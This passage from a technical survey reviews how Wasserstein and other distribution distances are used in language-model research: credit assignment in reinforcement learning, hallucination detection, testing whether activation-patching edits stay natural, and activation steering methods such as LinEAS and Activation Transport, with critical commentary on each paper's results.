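Comparing parts of answers could show where a mistake happened. This would be useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. The usual algorithm, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. If a solution is correct for 400 tokens and then goes wrong, training discourages the first 400 tokens as much as the mistake.

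*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* introduces SHEAR, a method that uses Wasserstein distances to share out the credit:

1. Cut every attempt into overlapping spans of tokens, and treat the last-layer activations in each span as a distribution.
2. Compute the distance from each span in a wrong attempt to every span in the correct attempts, using Sinkhorn's algorithm, and keep the smallest. Do the same for spans in correct attempts, comparing them with the wrong ones.
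3. Give each token the largest value among the spans that contain it, divided by the average length of the activation vectors.
4. Multiply the token's credit or blame by this weight.

Keeping the smallest distance means that a span counts as different only if it resembles no span from attempts with the opposite outcome. This keeps steps that correct and wrong attempts share from getting extra blame, but a valid, unusual step in a failed attempt still gets it.

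The researchers first checked whether the distance tracks the quality of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made eight attempts at each of 500 maths problems, and they kept the 83.8% of problems with both correct and wrong attempts. They cut the attempts off at intervals of 25 tokens, had the model finish each shortened attempt 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They also computed the distance from the latest 100 tokens to the closest match among attempts with the opposite result.

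Averaged over problems, the success rate fell and the distance rose as attempts went on, with a rank correlation of −0.96. That correlation is less informative than it looks, because any two quantities that drift steadily with position will be strongly correlated. Changes within a single attempt are better evidence. When the success rate changed by at least one completion in 16 between neighbouring cut-off points, that change had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance, so the local signal is real but noisy.

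The cosine distance between the average activations of two spans would be an alternative that takes less compute. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* justifies using transport by arguing that a reasoning error changes the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. The two correlations don't establish this, since the means alone might track the success rate equally well.

With 100 tokens and thousands of coordinates, sampling error could also add a large and roughly constant amount to every distance. This wouldn't change which spans look most different, but it would bring the weights closer together. If the error contributed 80 and the real differences ranged from 0 to 8, the largest weight would be only 10% above the smallest. Subtracting the distance measured between samples from the same distribution would reduce the problem.

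In training, SHEAR improved on standard GRPO across five maths benchmarks and five coding benchmarks, and did well against methods that train a separate model to grade each step. These results are good evidence that uneven credit helps in more than one domain, but weaker evidence for the benefit of transport in particular.

### An answer and its source text

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a search step adds relevant passages to the prompt, a single answer can be compared with the prompt instead. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the activations of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's tokens. They expect invented content to lie farther from the prompt. Average lengths in their tests ranged from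 256 to 848 tokens for prompts and from 9 to 267 for answers.

MMD estimates from short answers are noisier than those from long ones, so raw values aren't comparable. Oblovatny and colleagues therefore simulate the MMD values each answer would produce if it had the same distribution as the prompt. They do this by randomly reweighting the tokens 2,048 times, giving neighbouring tokens similar weights because their activations are related. The score is roughly the share of simulated values below the observed one. This score beat the raw MMD in 11 of 15 comparisons. For Llama-2-13B's answers to questions about web passages, it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65.

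They use the outputs of up to six attention heads (the separate units of an attention block), which they choose with labelled examples. The table compares their method with maximum entropy, one of the simplest baselines, which is based on how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were.

| Model | Method | Web passages | News summaries | SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MMD | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
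| | Maximum entropy | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMD | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMD | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

MMD was much better on SQuAD, where answers are short and come from a single passage. On the longer texts, the differences between the two methods were mostly within the error ranges of 0.03 to 0.07. Since a correct SQuAD answer is usually a phrase from the passage, MMD may partly detect copying, which would explain why its advantage disappears on summaries. Oblovatny and colleagues list a trained linear classifier of hidden states among their baselines but leave it out of their results tables. It would have been the most useful comparison, because their method needs labelled examples too.

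They also tested whether heads chosen on a different task would still work. Natural language inference datasets consist of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence supports or contradicts the second. With heads chosen on one such dataset, SNLI, the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.86 for Mistral-7B and 0.94 for Llama-2-13B, but only 0.54 for Llama-2-7B. With heads chosen on a similar dataset, MNLI, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three models, which is worse than guessing. The method can therefore work without labelled hallucinations, but a user who has none could not tell which dataset to choose heads on.

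### Changes from layer to layer

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against Wasserstein distances. For each token in an answer of up to 128 tokens, it takes the model's hidden state at every second layer and applies a softmax to the coordinates. It then computes the Wasserstein distance and the cosine similarity between consecutive selected layers and averages each over the answer's tokens. A small network learns to predict hallucinations from these averages, similar measures for attention, and the model's token probabilities.

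The distribution here is made from one activation's coordinates, not a set of activations, which makes the Wasserstein distance hard to interpret. If the cost of moving mass depends on the coordinates' positions in the list, the result depends on an arbitrary order. If the method compares the sorted values instead, it ignores which coordinate has which value. The softmax also gives nearly all the mass to any coordinate much larger than the others, as a few often are in language models.

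Alansari and colleagues trained and tested the detector on six models that can answer in Arabic. They used HalluScore, an Arabic benchmark, and both the English version and an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC when the training data matches the test data and when it doesn't.

| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on the same | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on English | HalluScore, trained on the same | HalluScore, trained on Arabic TruthfulQA |
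|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Transfer from English to Arabic worked well for Phi-4-mini and Aya but failed completely for Allam and Silma, the two models specialised in Arabic. Transfer to HalluScore looks better, and four models did better with training data from the other benchmark than with HalluScore's own. But these numbers are unreliable because the models got almost every question wrong. Judging by the reported F1 scores, Phi-4-mini answered about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly, so its rise from 0.57 to 0.72 depends on how the detector ranked those few answers.

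Alansari and colleagues then plotted the two measures layer by layer for example answers. The shape of the Wasserstein curves depended mostly on the model and was much the same for true and false answers and across languages. The curves peaked around the middle layers for Allam, rose gradually for Ministral, and spiked early for Qwen2.5 and Silma. The cosine curves for true and false answers separated more, especially in the later layers of several models. The researchers conclude that cosine similarity is the stronger signal for detecting hallucinations.

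This judgement is based on plots of a few examples, without a score. In the tests where they trained the detector on one group of features at a time, hidden-state features were generally the most useful, but that group contains both Wasserstein and cosine features. Training a separate detector on each would have shown how much each contributes. The finding also applies only to distances between the coordinates of single activations, so it doesn't contradict the results for clouds of tokens. It is a good reason not to assume that a Wasserstein distance will help just because it uses more of the data than a cosine.

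## Testing whether interventions keep activations natural

Many interpretability experiments change a network's activations to find out what the network uses them for. The simplest is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another.

In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher records the activations on the first prompt, then reruns the second with the activation at one layer and token position replaced by the recorded one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays "Rome", the model holds the information somewhere else. Researchers repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

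### Editing part of an activation

Replacing a whole activation carries over everything the model has stored there. To test a narrower claim, researchers replace only part of it, but the relevant part may lie along any direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the directions by gradient descent. DAS starts from a hypothesis, written as a simple program with variables, about how the model solves a task. It then works as follows:

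1. Rotate the activations from two inputs, the target and the source, using a rotation that the method learns.
2. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the target with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the model.
4. Compare the output with what the program would give if one variable took its value from the source, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often. The model's own weights stay fixed.

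Suppose a model stores a quantity in the sum of two coordinates. The target is (3, 1) and the source is (1, 5). The right rotation has one axis along the sum and one along the difference. Replacing the target's sum of 4 with the source's sum of 6, while keeping the target's difference of 2, gives (4, 2).

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of edits after which the model's output matches the program's. Researchers using standard DAS have to search for a good *k* by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains, while the Boundless DAS variant learns *k*.

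### How a swap leaves the natural distribution

These experiments assume that the model could have produced the edited activation on its own. If it couldn't, the output shows how the model reacts to a strange activation, which may reveal little about how it handles ordinary inputs. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often the assumption fails and when the failure matters. They mention patching experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

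Even swapping a coordinate between two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside it, at a distance of √2 × *r* from the centre. No swap can land farther out, because neither coordinate can exceed *r*. If the natural activations instead filled a rectangle with its sides along the axes, every swap would stay inside it, since any value of one coordinate could occur with any value of the other.

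The distribution can also change without any extreme points. Suppose two Gaussian coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Swapping the first coordinate between randomly chosen inputs leaves each coordinate's distribution unchanged, but the correlation drops to zero. The difference of means between the natural and edited activations is therefore zero, while their order-2 Wasserstein distance is 0.78.

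### Three kinds of edit in language models

Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between natural and edited residual stream activations for three common intervention methods.

| Method | What the edit does | Model | Activations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds or subtracts the difference of means between two conditions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each |
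| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| Boundless DAS | Swaps a learned part of the activation | Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters | 1,000 |

The paper approximates the distance with Sinkhorn's algorithm and subtracts a same-distribution baseline. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. The paper plots the sizes of these gaps but doesn't list the values.

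The paper gives the formula for the order-1 distance, but the software setting it reports uses half the squared distance as the transport cost. This probably makes the baseline easier to subtract, because a shift in high dimension adds its full squared length to the squared distance but barely changes the distance itself, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

Comparing means would find no gap for mean-difference patching, because adding the difference between two conditions' means gives the edited activations the same mean as the condition they are supposed to imitate. Any remaining distance comes from the shape of the distribution. Grant and colleagues also plotted seven other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation, but not the difference of means, so it is unclear how much of the gap a comparison of means would have found for the other two methods.

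They chose layer 10 for their two-dimensional plot of mean-difference patching because it had the smallest gap of any layer, but they note that the gap did not necessarily match how divergent the activations looked to them.

### Equal distances, different mechanisms

A large distance can be harmless if the change doesn't affect the outputs of later layers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues give the example of adding (1, 1) to the input of two neurons with weights (1, −1) and (2, −2), which changes neither neuron's output.

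A change can be harmless even in a direction that later layers use. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, so the natural activations include (1, 1) and (50, 50), and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Replacing the second coordinate of (50, 50) with that of (1, 1) gives (50, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the sign and therefore the output stay the same.

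To illustrate harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four input coordinates and three ReLU neurons. The neurons' outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Neuron 1 computes 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5, neuron 2 computes *h*₂ − 0.5, and neuron 3 computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄. Each class has two natural activations. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the class B activations gives the last two rows.

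| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed in changing the classification from B to A, but the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0) does so only through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The edit to (0, 0, 1, 1) produces exactly the same neuron outputs as a natural class A activation.

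Each edited activation is 0.87 from both class A activations, and no natural activation of either class is nearer. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the edited set and class A is therefore also 0.87, although their means are equal. Comparing the distributions reveals a difference that comparing the means doesn't, but it doesn't show which edit to distrust, because both edited activations are equally far from class A.

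Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In this example, the check correctly rejects the edit through neuron 3. But it also rejects the edit that used neuron 1 in the normal way, because both edited activations move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose score is 0.

A small change can be harmful too. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network adds up four coordinates with weights 1, −1, ½ and ½, and its decision depends on the sign of the sum. On natural inputs, the first two coordinates are always equal, so their contributions cancel. Patching the second coordinate of (1, 1, 1, 1) with that of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the sum goes from 1 to −1. This matches the source's sum, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the second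 coordinate to decide. If the last two coordinates were 0.1 instead of 1, raising the second coordinate from 1 to 1.2 would be enough to flip the sign. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

Some effects of an edit appear only in certain contexts. An extended version of the three-neuron network has a third class, C, that becomes likelier as a separate context value rises. With the example's weights, the network predicts class C for natural activations only when the context value is above 1.25. After the edit that activates neuron 3, the threshold falls to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only at low context values would miss this effect, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

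Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The talk distinguishes finding "a computational pathway" that does something from finding "the computational pathway" that does it. An edit that works through neuron 3 supports the weaker claim, because the network contains that route to class A, but it doesn't support the claim that the network normally uses it.

### The counterfactual latent loss

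Grant and colleagues tried to prevent harmful divergence by reducing all divergence along the directions that DAS finds. They adapted the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, a training objective from earlier work by Grant. The loss relies on the program behind a DAS experiment, which specifies the values the variables should have after an edit, so one can look for natural activations with those values.

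The artificial task has ten classes, arranged in a grid with two values of one variable and five of another. Suppose the target has values (−1, 0), the source has (1, 3), and the edit replaces the target's second value with the source's. The edited activation should then resemble natural activations with values (−1, 3). The CL loss averages those natural activations and penalises the edited activation's distance from the average. The penalty is half the squared distance minus half the cosine similarity, measured only along the directions assigned to the variable. Researchers can add this loss to the usual DAS objective with an adjustable weight. Training changes the rotation and keeps the network fixed.

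In an early version of the paper, training on the CL loss instead of the usual objective cut the earth mover's distance along the two meaningful coordinates from 0.043 to 0.024, with about the same accuracy (97.7% against 98.1%). In a later version with a revised set-up, the drop was larger, from 0.032 to 0.007.

One experiment tested generalisation by splitting eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group, fitting the rotation on one, and testing it on the other. Rotations trained with the CL loss transferred better. In a regression over 30 trained rotations, the earth mover's distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy, and accuracy was about 0.3 points lower for each extra 0.01 of distance. The runs used three different training objectives, though, so the regression can't separate the effect of distance from other effects of the objective.

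They also added the CL loss to Boundless DAS on Alpaca, in an existing experiment about prices. Prices take so many values that the dataset rarely contained a natural activation with the right combination, so they generated a matching text for every edit. The loss lowered the earth mover's distance, and accuracy held up.

This shows that the original edits were farther from natural activations than necessary. It doesn't show that the extra distance was harmful, because nobody knows which of Alpaca's edits, if any, used a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss isn't specific to harmful divergence, which they have no reliable way to identify. The loss also needs a program precise enough to determine which natural activations match each edit.

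### Can a distance find the harmful edits?

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models (models that score the answers of other models) that automatically checks whether patched activations look natural. The library fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and flags any patched activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and pernicious otherwise.

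Neither step seems reliable. For a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, a typical natural activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all natural activations. Researchers patch activations to find large effects, so the second step would label the most successful patches pernicious, whatever mechanism they used.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, ran a better test by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They added units with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units are inactive on all the prompts but an edit can activate them. Disabling the units shows whether a successful edit depended on them. They ran this check on about 1.4 million edits, on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said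 that".

The table shows AUROC on the pronoun task, counting only edits that produced the intended answer. AUROC here is the chance that a success through a planted pathway scores higher than a genuine success. In the "out of range" rows, the pathway pushes 64 existing neurons beyond their usual values. In the "in range" rows, it changes 128 neurons but keeps each one within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

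| Model | Planted pathway | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Out of range | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | In range | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Out of range | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| | In range | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Out of range | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | In range | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
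| Qwen2.5-7B | Out of range | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | In range | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Among successful edits, the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance in every row at identifying those that worked through planted pathways, because they were generally closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. Among all edits, including failed ones, the same distance identified those that relied mainly on a planted pathway better than chance (0.53 to 0.84 across both tasks).

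They did not test a Wasserstein distance, which scores a set of edits rather than each edit separately. But it is built from the same distances between points, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

The clamping columns show results from the paper's own method. It reruns each edit while holding every later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The version in the last column first projects the later activations onto nearby natural ones. Clamping worked well when individual neurons left their usual range. Projection helped with pathways whose neurons stayed in range in the Pythia models, but no method worked reliably for such pathways in Qwen2.5-7B.

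DAS often found hidden pathways by accident. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with pathways other than the in-range type, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted units. In GPT-2, they added a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers, whereas the CL loss penalises the edited activation itself. The penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Barring DAS from the directions the model really uses didn't help. Fewer edits succeeded, but over 90% of those that did still relied on planted units.

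Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The one exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS could use neither the direction it would normally choose nor the main direction of variation. In that case, 49 of 154 successful edits on a grammar task depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. But the test would miss most in-range pathways, since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted in-range ones.

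An earth mover's distance well above its baseline is therefore a good reason to look at the later layers before claiming that an edit reveals the model's usual mechanism. A distance near the baseline doesn't rule out a problem in those layers. Copying whole activations from one set of prompts to another, as in the Eiffel Tower example, inserts only activations that the model produced itself, so their distance from the natural ones is zero at that layer. But the later layers combine an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt with others from the Colosseum prompt, which might never happen on natural text.

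Some claims don't require a small distance between the intervened and natural activations. If a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the model's answer, the change in the answer is enough evidence.

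## Steering by moving one activation distribution onto another

Researchers who steer a model usually start with two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless comments, and try to make activations that resemble the first set's more like the second set's. This can be framed as a transport problem, and the methods differ mainly in the kind of map they allow.

### Adding the difference of means

The most common map adds the same vector, the difference of means, to every activation. To reduce toxicity, researchers subtract the mean activation for toxic text at one layer from the mean for harmless text, multiply the result by a strength, and add it to every token's activation at that layer as the model generates text.

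At strength 1, the average of the toxic activations lands exactly on the harmless average. Larger strengths push past it.

If two activation distributions differ only by a shift, as two Gaussians with equal covariance do, difference-of-means steering is the optimal transport map between them for squared Euclidean distance in activation space. It moves every point by the distance between the means, and no transport plan can achieve a smaller mean squared distance. Steering with the pullback Fisher metric instead weighs each change in activation by its effect on the output.

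Shifting activations by the difference of means can fail completely when the distributions differ in shape. In the six-number example, the neuron outputs 0, 1 and 5 have the same mean as the target values 1, 2 and 3, so the shift is zero at any strength, and the neuron that subtracts 4 still outputs 1 when it receives the 5.

### Matching the covariance too

Two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances *A* and *B* have an exact optimal map:

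*T*(*x*) = μ₂ + *M*(*x* − μ₁), with *M* = *A*^(−½) (*A*^½ *B* *A*^½)^½ *A*^(−½).

If *A* = *B*, the middle factor is the square root of *A*², which is *A*, so *M* is the identity matrix and the map becomes *x* + μ₂ − μ₁. In one dimension, *M* is the ratio of the standard deviations. For the six numbers, it is √(2/14), or about 0.38, and the map sends 0, 1 and 5 to about 1.2, 1.6 and 3.1.

With several coordinates, *M* can also change correlations. For example, the source might have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target the same means and standard deviations but a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is again zero, but *M* stretches the source distribution by a factor of 1.38 along one diagonal and shrinks it to 0.32 of its width along the other.

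*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses this map for knowledge editing, which means changing a fact that a model has learned. For each edit, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". The source activations come from these prompts, and the target activations come from the same prompts preceded by an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. The method fits the map between the two sets at the last token in the last layer, and applies it only to new prompts within a fixed distance of the edit's prompts.

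The team compared the full map with a plain difference-of-means shift, using the same test to decide when to apply each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two old models. A two-step question, such as one asking for the name of the new president's son, requires combining the new fact with another one.

| Model | Test | Shift only | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Edited prompt | 85.1 | 97.0 |
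| | Paraphrases | 35.5 | 84.9 |
| | Two-step questions | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Edited prompt | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| | Paraphrases | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| | Two-step questions | 20.8 | 44.3 |

The gain on paraphrases is very large, probably because the full map can pull them closer together. A shift leaves them as spread out as before, so an unusual paraphrase stays far from the target's centre. If that is the reason, a much simpler method might work as well, which is to replace each activation with the average target activation and so remove the spread. Scialanga and colleagues did not test this.

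When there are far fewer samples than coordinates, the covariances also need shrinkage, so the software adds a constant to every variance before it computes the map. In a direction where neither set of samples varies, the two adjusted variances are equal, and the map only shifts the activations. The map therefore acts like plain steering in most directions, and the extra accuracy comes from the few in which the paraphrases vary.

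### Shifting and rescaling each coordinate

A full map needs a matrix entry for every pair of coordinates. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Activation Transport, which treats each coordinate separately and needs two numbers for each. The simpler version, Mean-AcT, shifts each coordinate by the difference of means. Linear-AcT sorts each coordinate's source and target values, pairs them in order as in any one-dimensional transport problem, and fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares.

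In the six-number example, the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 3). The source values deviate from their mean by −2, −1 and 3, and the target values deviate from theirs by −1, 0 and 1. The slope is the sum of the products of the paired deviations, 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, divided by the sum of the squared source deviations, 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The fitted line sends 0, 1 and 5 to about 1.3, 1.6 and 3.1. The order-2 distance to the target falls from 1.41 to 0.27, and the neuron that subtracts 4 now outputs 0 on all three inputs, as it does on the target values.

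The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared target deviations instead, which would give a slope of 5/2 and map the values to −3, −0.5 and 9.5. This must be a misprint because it contradicts the paper's least-squares definition.

Mapping each coordinate separately can't target the correlations between coordinates. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, each coordinate already has the right distribution, so Linear-AcT leaves the activations unchanged.

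The method has several other features:

- It fits the layers in order. After fitting the first layer's map, it reruns the model with that map in place before fitting the next one, so that later maps don't correct the same difference twice.
- The strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map), and values in between move each activation part of the way.
- When removing a behaviour, it leaves a value alone if it lies outside the range of the source data, where the fitted line is least reliable.
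- It fits the maps to averages over each text's tokens but applies them to single tokens. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so a slope that suits the averages may not suit the tokens.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. For toxicity, the models continued 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and a classifier marked the toxic continuations. For truthfulness, the models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

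| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic continuations (%) | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | Truthful answers (%) | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic continuations (%) | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| | Truthful answers (%) | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Rescaling made no difference to toxicity and improved truthfulness by at most one point. On Gemma, it also made fluency slightly worse. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, initially 13.98, rose by 0.81 with Linear-AcT and by 0.23 with Mean-AcT.

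The benefit of rescaling was clearer when steering Gemma to write about a chosen concept. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the median share of sentences containing the concept was 87%, while Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5. If the same strength works best across tasks, users don't have to search for the right setting each time. For toxicity, however, Mean-AcT also worked best at 1.

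### Training all the layers together

When the maps are fitted layer by layer, each one accounts for earlier maps but not for its own effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which keeps one shift and one scale per coordinate but trains all the maps together. Its loss is the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the steered source values and the target values for each coordinate, summed over all coordinates and layers. Gradient descent adjusts the maps while the model's weights stay fixed.

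The loss at each layer ignores correlations between coordinates, as Linear-AcT does. But later layers mix the coordinates, so a wrong correlation in one layer can lead to wrong distributions of individual coordinates there. Joint training can therefore correct some differences that separate fitting misses.

The main test used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on the same kind of prompts as before and on TET, a harder set. It also shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

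| Model | Method | Toxic (%) | Toxic, TET (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Unsteered | 3.00 | 23.1 | 13.67 | 61.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.50 | 13.9 | 13.88 | 60.1 |
| | LinEAS | 1.07 | 12.7 | 14.10 | 60.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | Unsteered | 4.00 | 13.4 | 14.79 | 53.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.60 | 7.8 | 14.78 | 52.4 |
| | LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.0 | 15.46 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Unsteered | 4.30 | 18.6 | 8.49 | 48.3 |
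| | Linear-AcT | 2.23 | 11.1 | 8.67 | 47.7 |
| | LinEAS | 2.30 | 12.1 | 8.38 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Unsteered | 3.92 | 25.2 | 10.67 | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 2.25 | 16.0 | 10.77 | 73.6 |
| | LinEAS | 1.88 | 15.4 | 10.83 | 73.6 |

LinEAS cut toxicity on the ordinary prompts by a factor of 1.9 to 5.5, while raising perplexity by less than 0.7 and lowering exam accuracy by less than a point. It clearly beat Linear-AcT on Gemma, but the gaps were small on the two Qwen models and there was no gain on DeepSeek-7B. Fitting took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

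The two methods differed in more than joint training. The team chose the best place in the network for each, which was the normalisation layers for LinEAS and the attention outputs for Linear-AcT. In Gemma, LinEAS also had twice as many parameters.

Plain difference-of-means steering did badly here. It hardly reduced toxicity when applied at the middle layer. Applied at every layer, it cut Gemma's toxicity to 0.80% but halved its exam accuracy, from 53% to 27%, and made DeepSeek-7B's text unusable. This damage comes more from the set-up than from the vector, because the residual stream carries each layer's shift forward, so adding the full difference again at every layer overshoots. Mean-AcT avoids this by fitting the layers in order. It did well in the earlier experiments, so it is the natural baseline for LinEAS, but the comparison omits it.

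Another baseline was reinforcement learning with the toxicity classifier itself as the reward. LinEAS matched or beat it on the ordinary prompts for Qwen-1.5B and Gemma, but the models trained with reinforcement learning were less toxic on TET in all four cases.

Joint training also works with fewer changed coordinates. With a penalty on the number of changed coordinates, Qwen-7B kept the same reduction in toxicity with about 1% of them changed, and its exam accuracy and fluency improved. Jointly trained maps for different concepts also combine better. When two maps were applied one after the other, both concepts appeared in the same text 19% of the time with LinEAS and 1.3% with Linear-AcT. Asking the model for both concepts worked 17% of the time, so LinEAS gains little over a prompt.

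A distance between distributions does not identify which inputs need steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found this when it added a learned, input-dependent strength to LinEAS. When trained on the Wasserstein loss alone, the strength went to nearly 1 for every input, which made the method almost the same as ordinary LinEAS. The paper fixed this by adding a second penalty for changing activations that should stay as they are. This penalty compares each activation with its own original, so it needs no transport.

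*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives more weight to the target texts that most strongly express the concept, judged by how much training on each text would raise the model's probability of concept-related completions. Unequal weights change the pairing. If the target values 1, 2 and 3 have weights ½, ¼ and ¼, the source value 0 still goes to 1, but the source value 1 splits evenly between 1 and 2. The paper reports better steering than the unweighted versions of both Activation Transport and LinEAS on toxicity, concepts and truthfulness.

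### Moving clusters to clusters

All of these maps treat each set of activations as a single cloud. Toxic comments include threats, insults and slurs, and if these occupy different regions, one map may not suit them all. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, proposed a method, CHaRS, that treats each set as several clusters:

1. Split the source activations and the target activations into clusters and find each cluster's centre.
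2. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to compute a transport plan between the two sets of centres, with squared distance as the cost.
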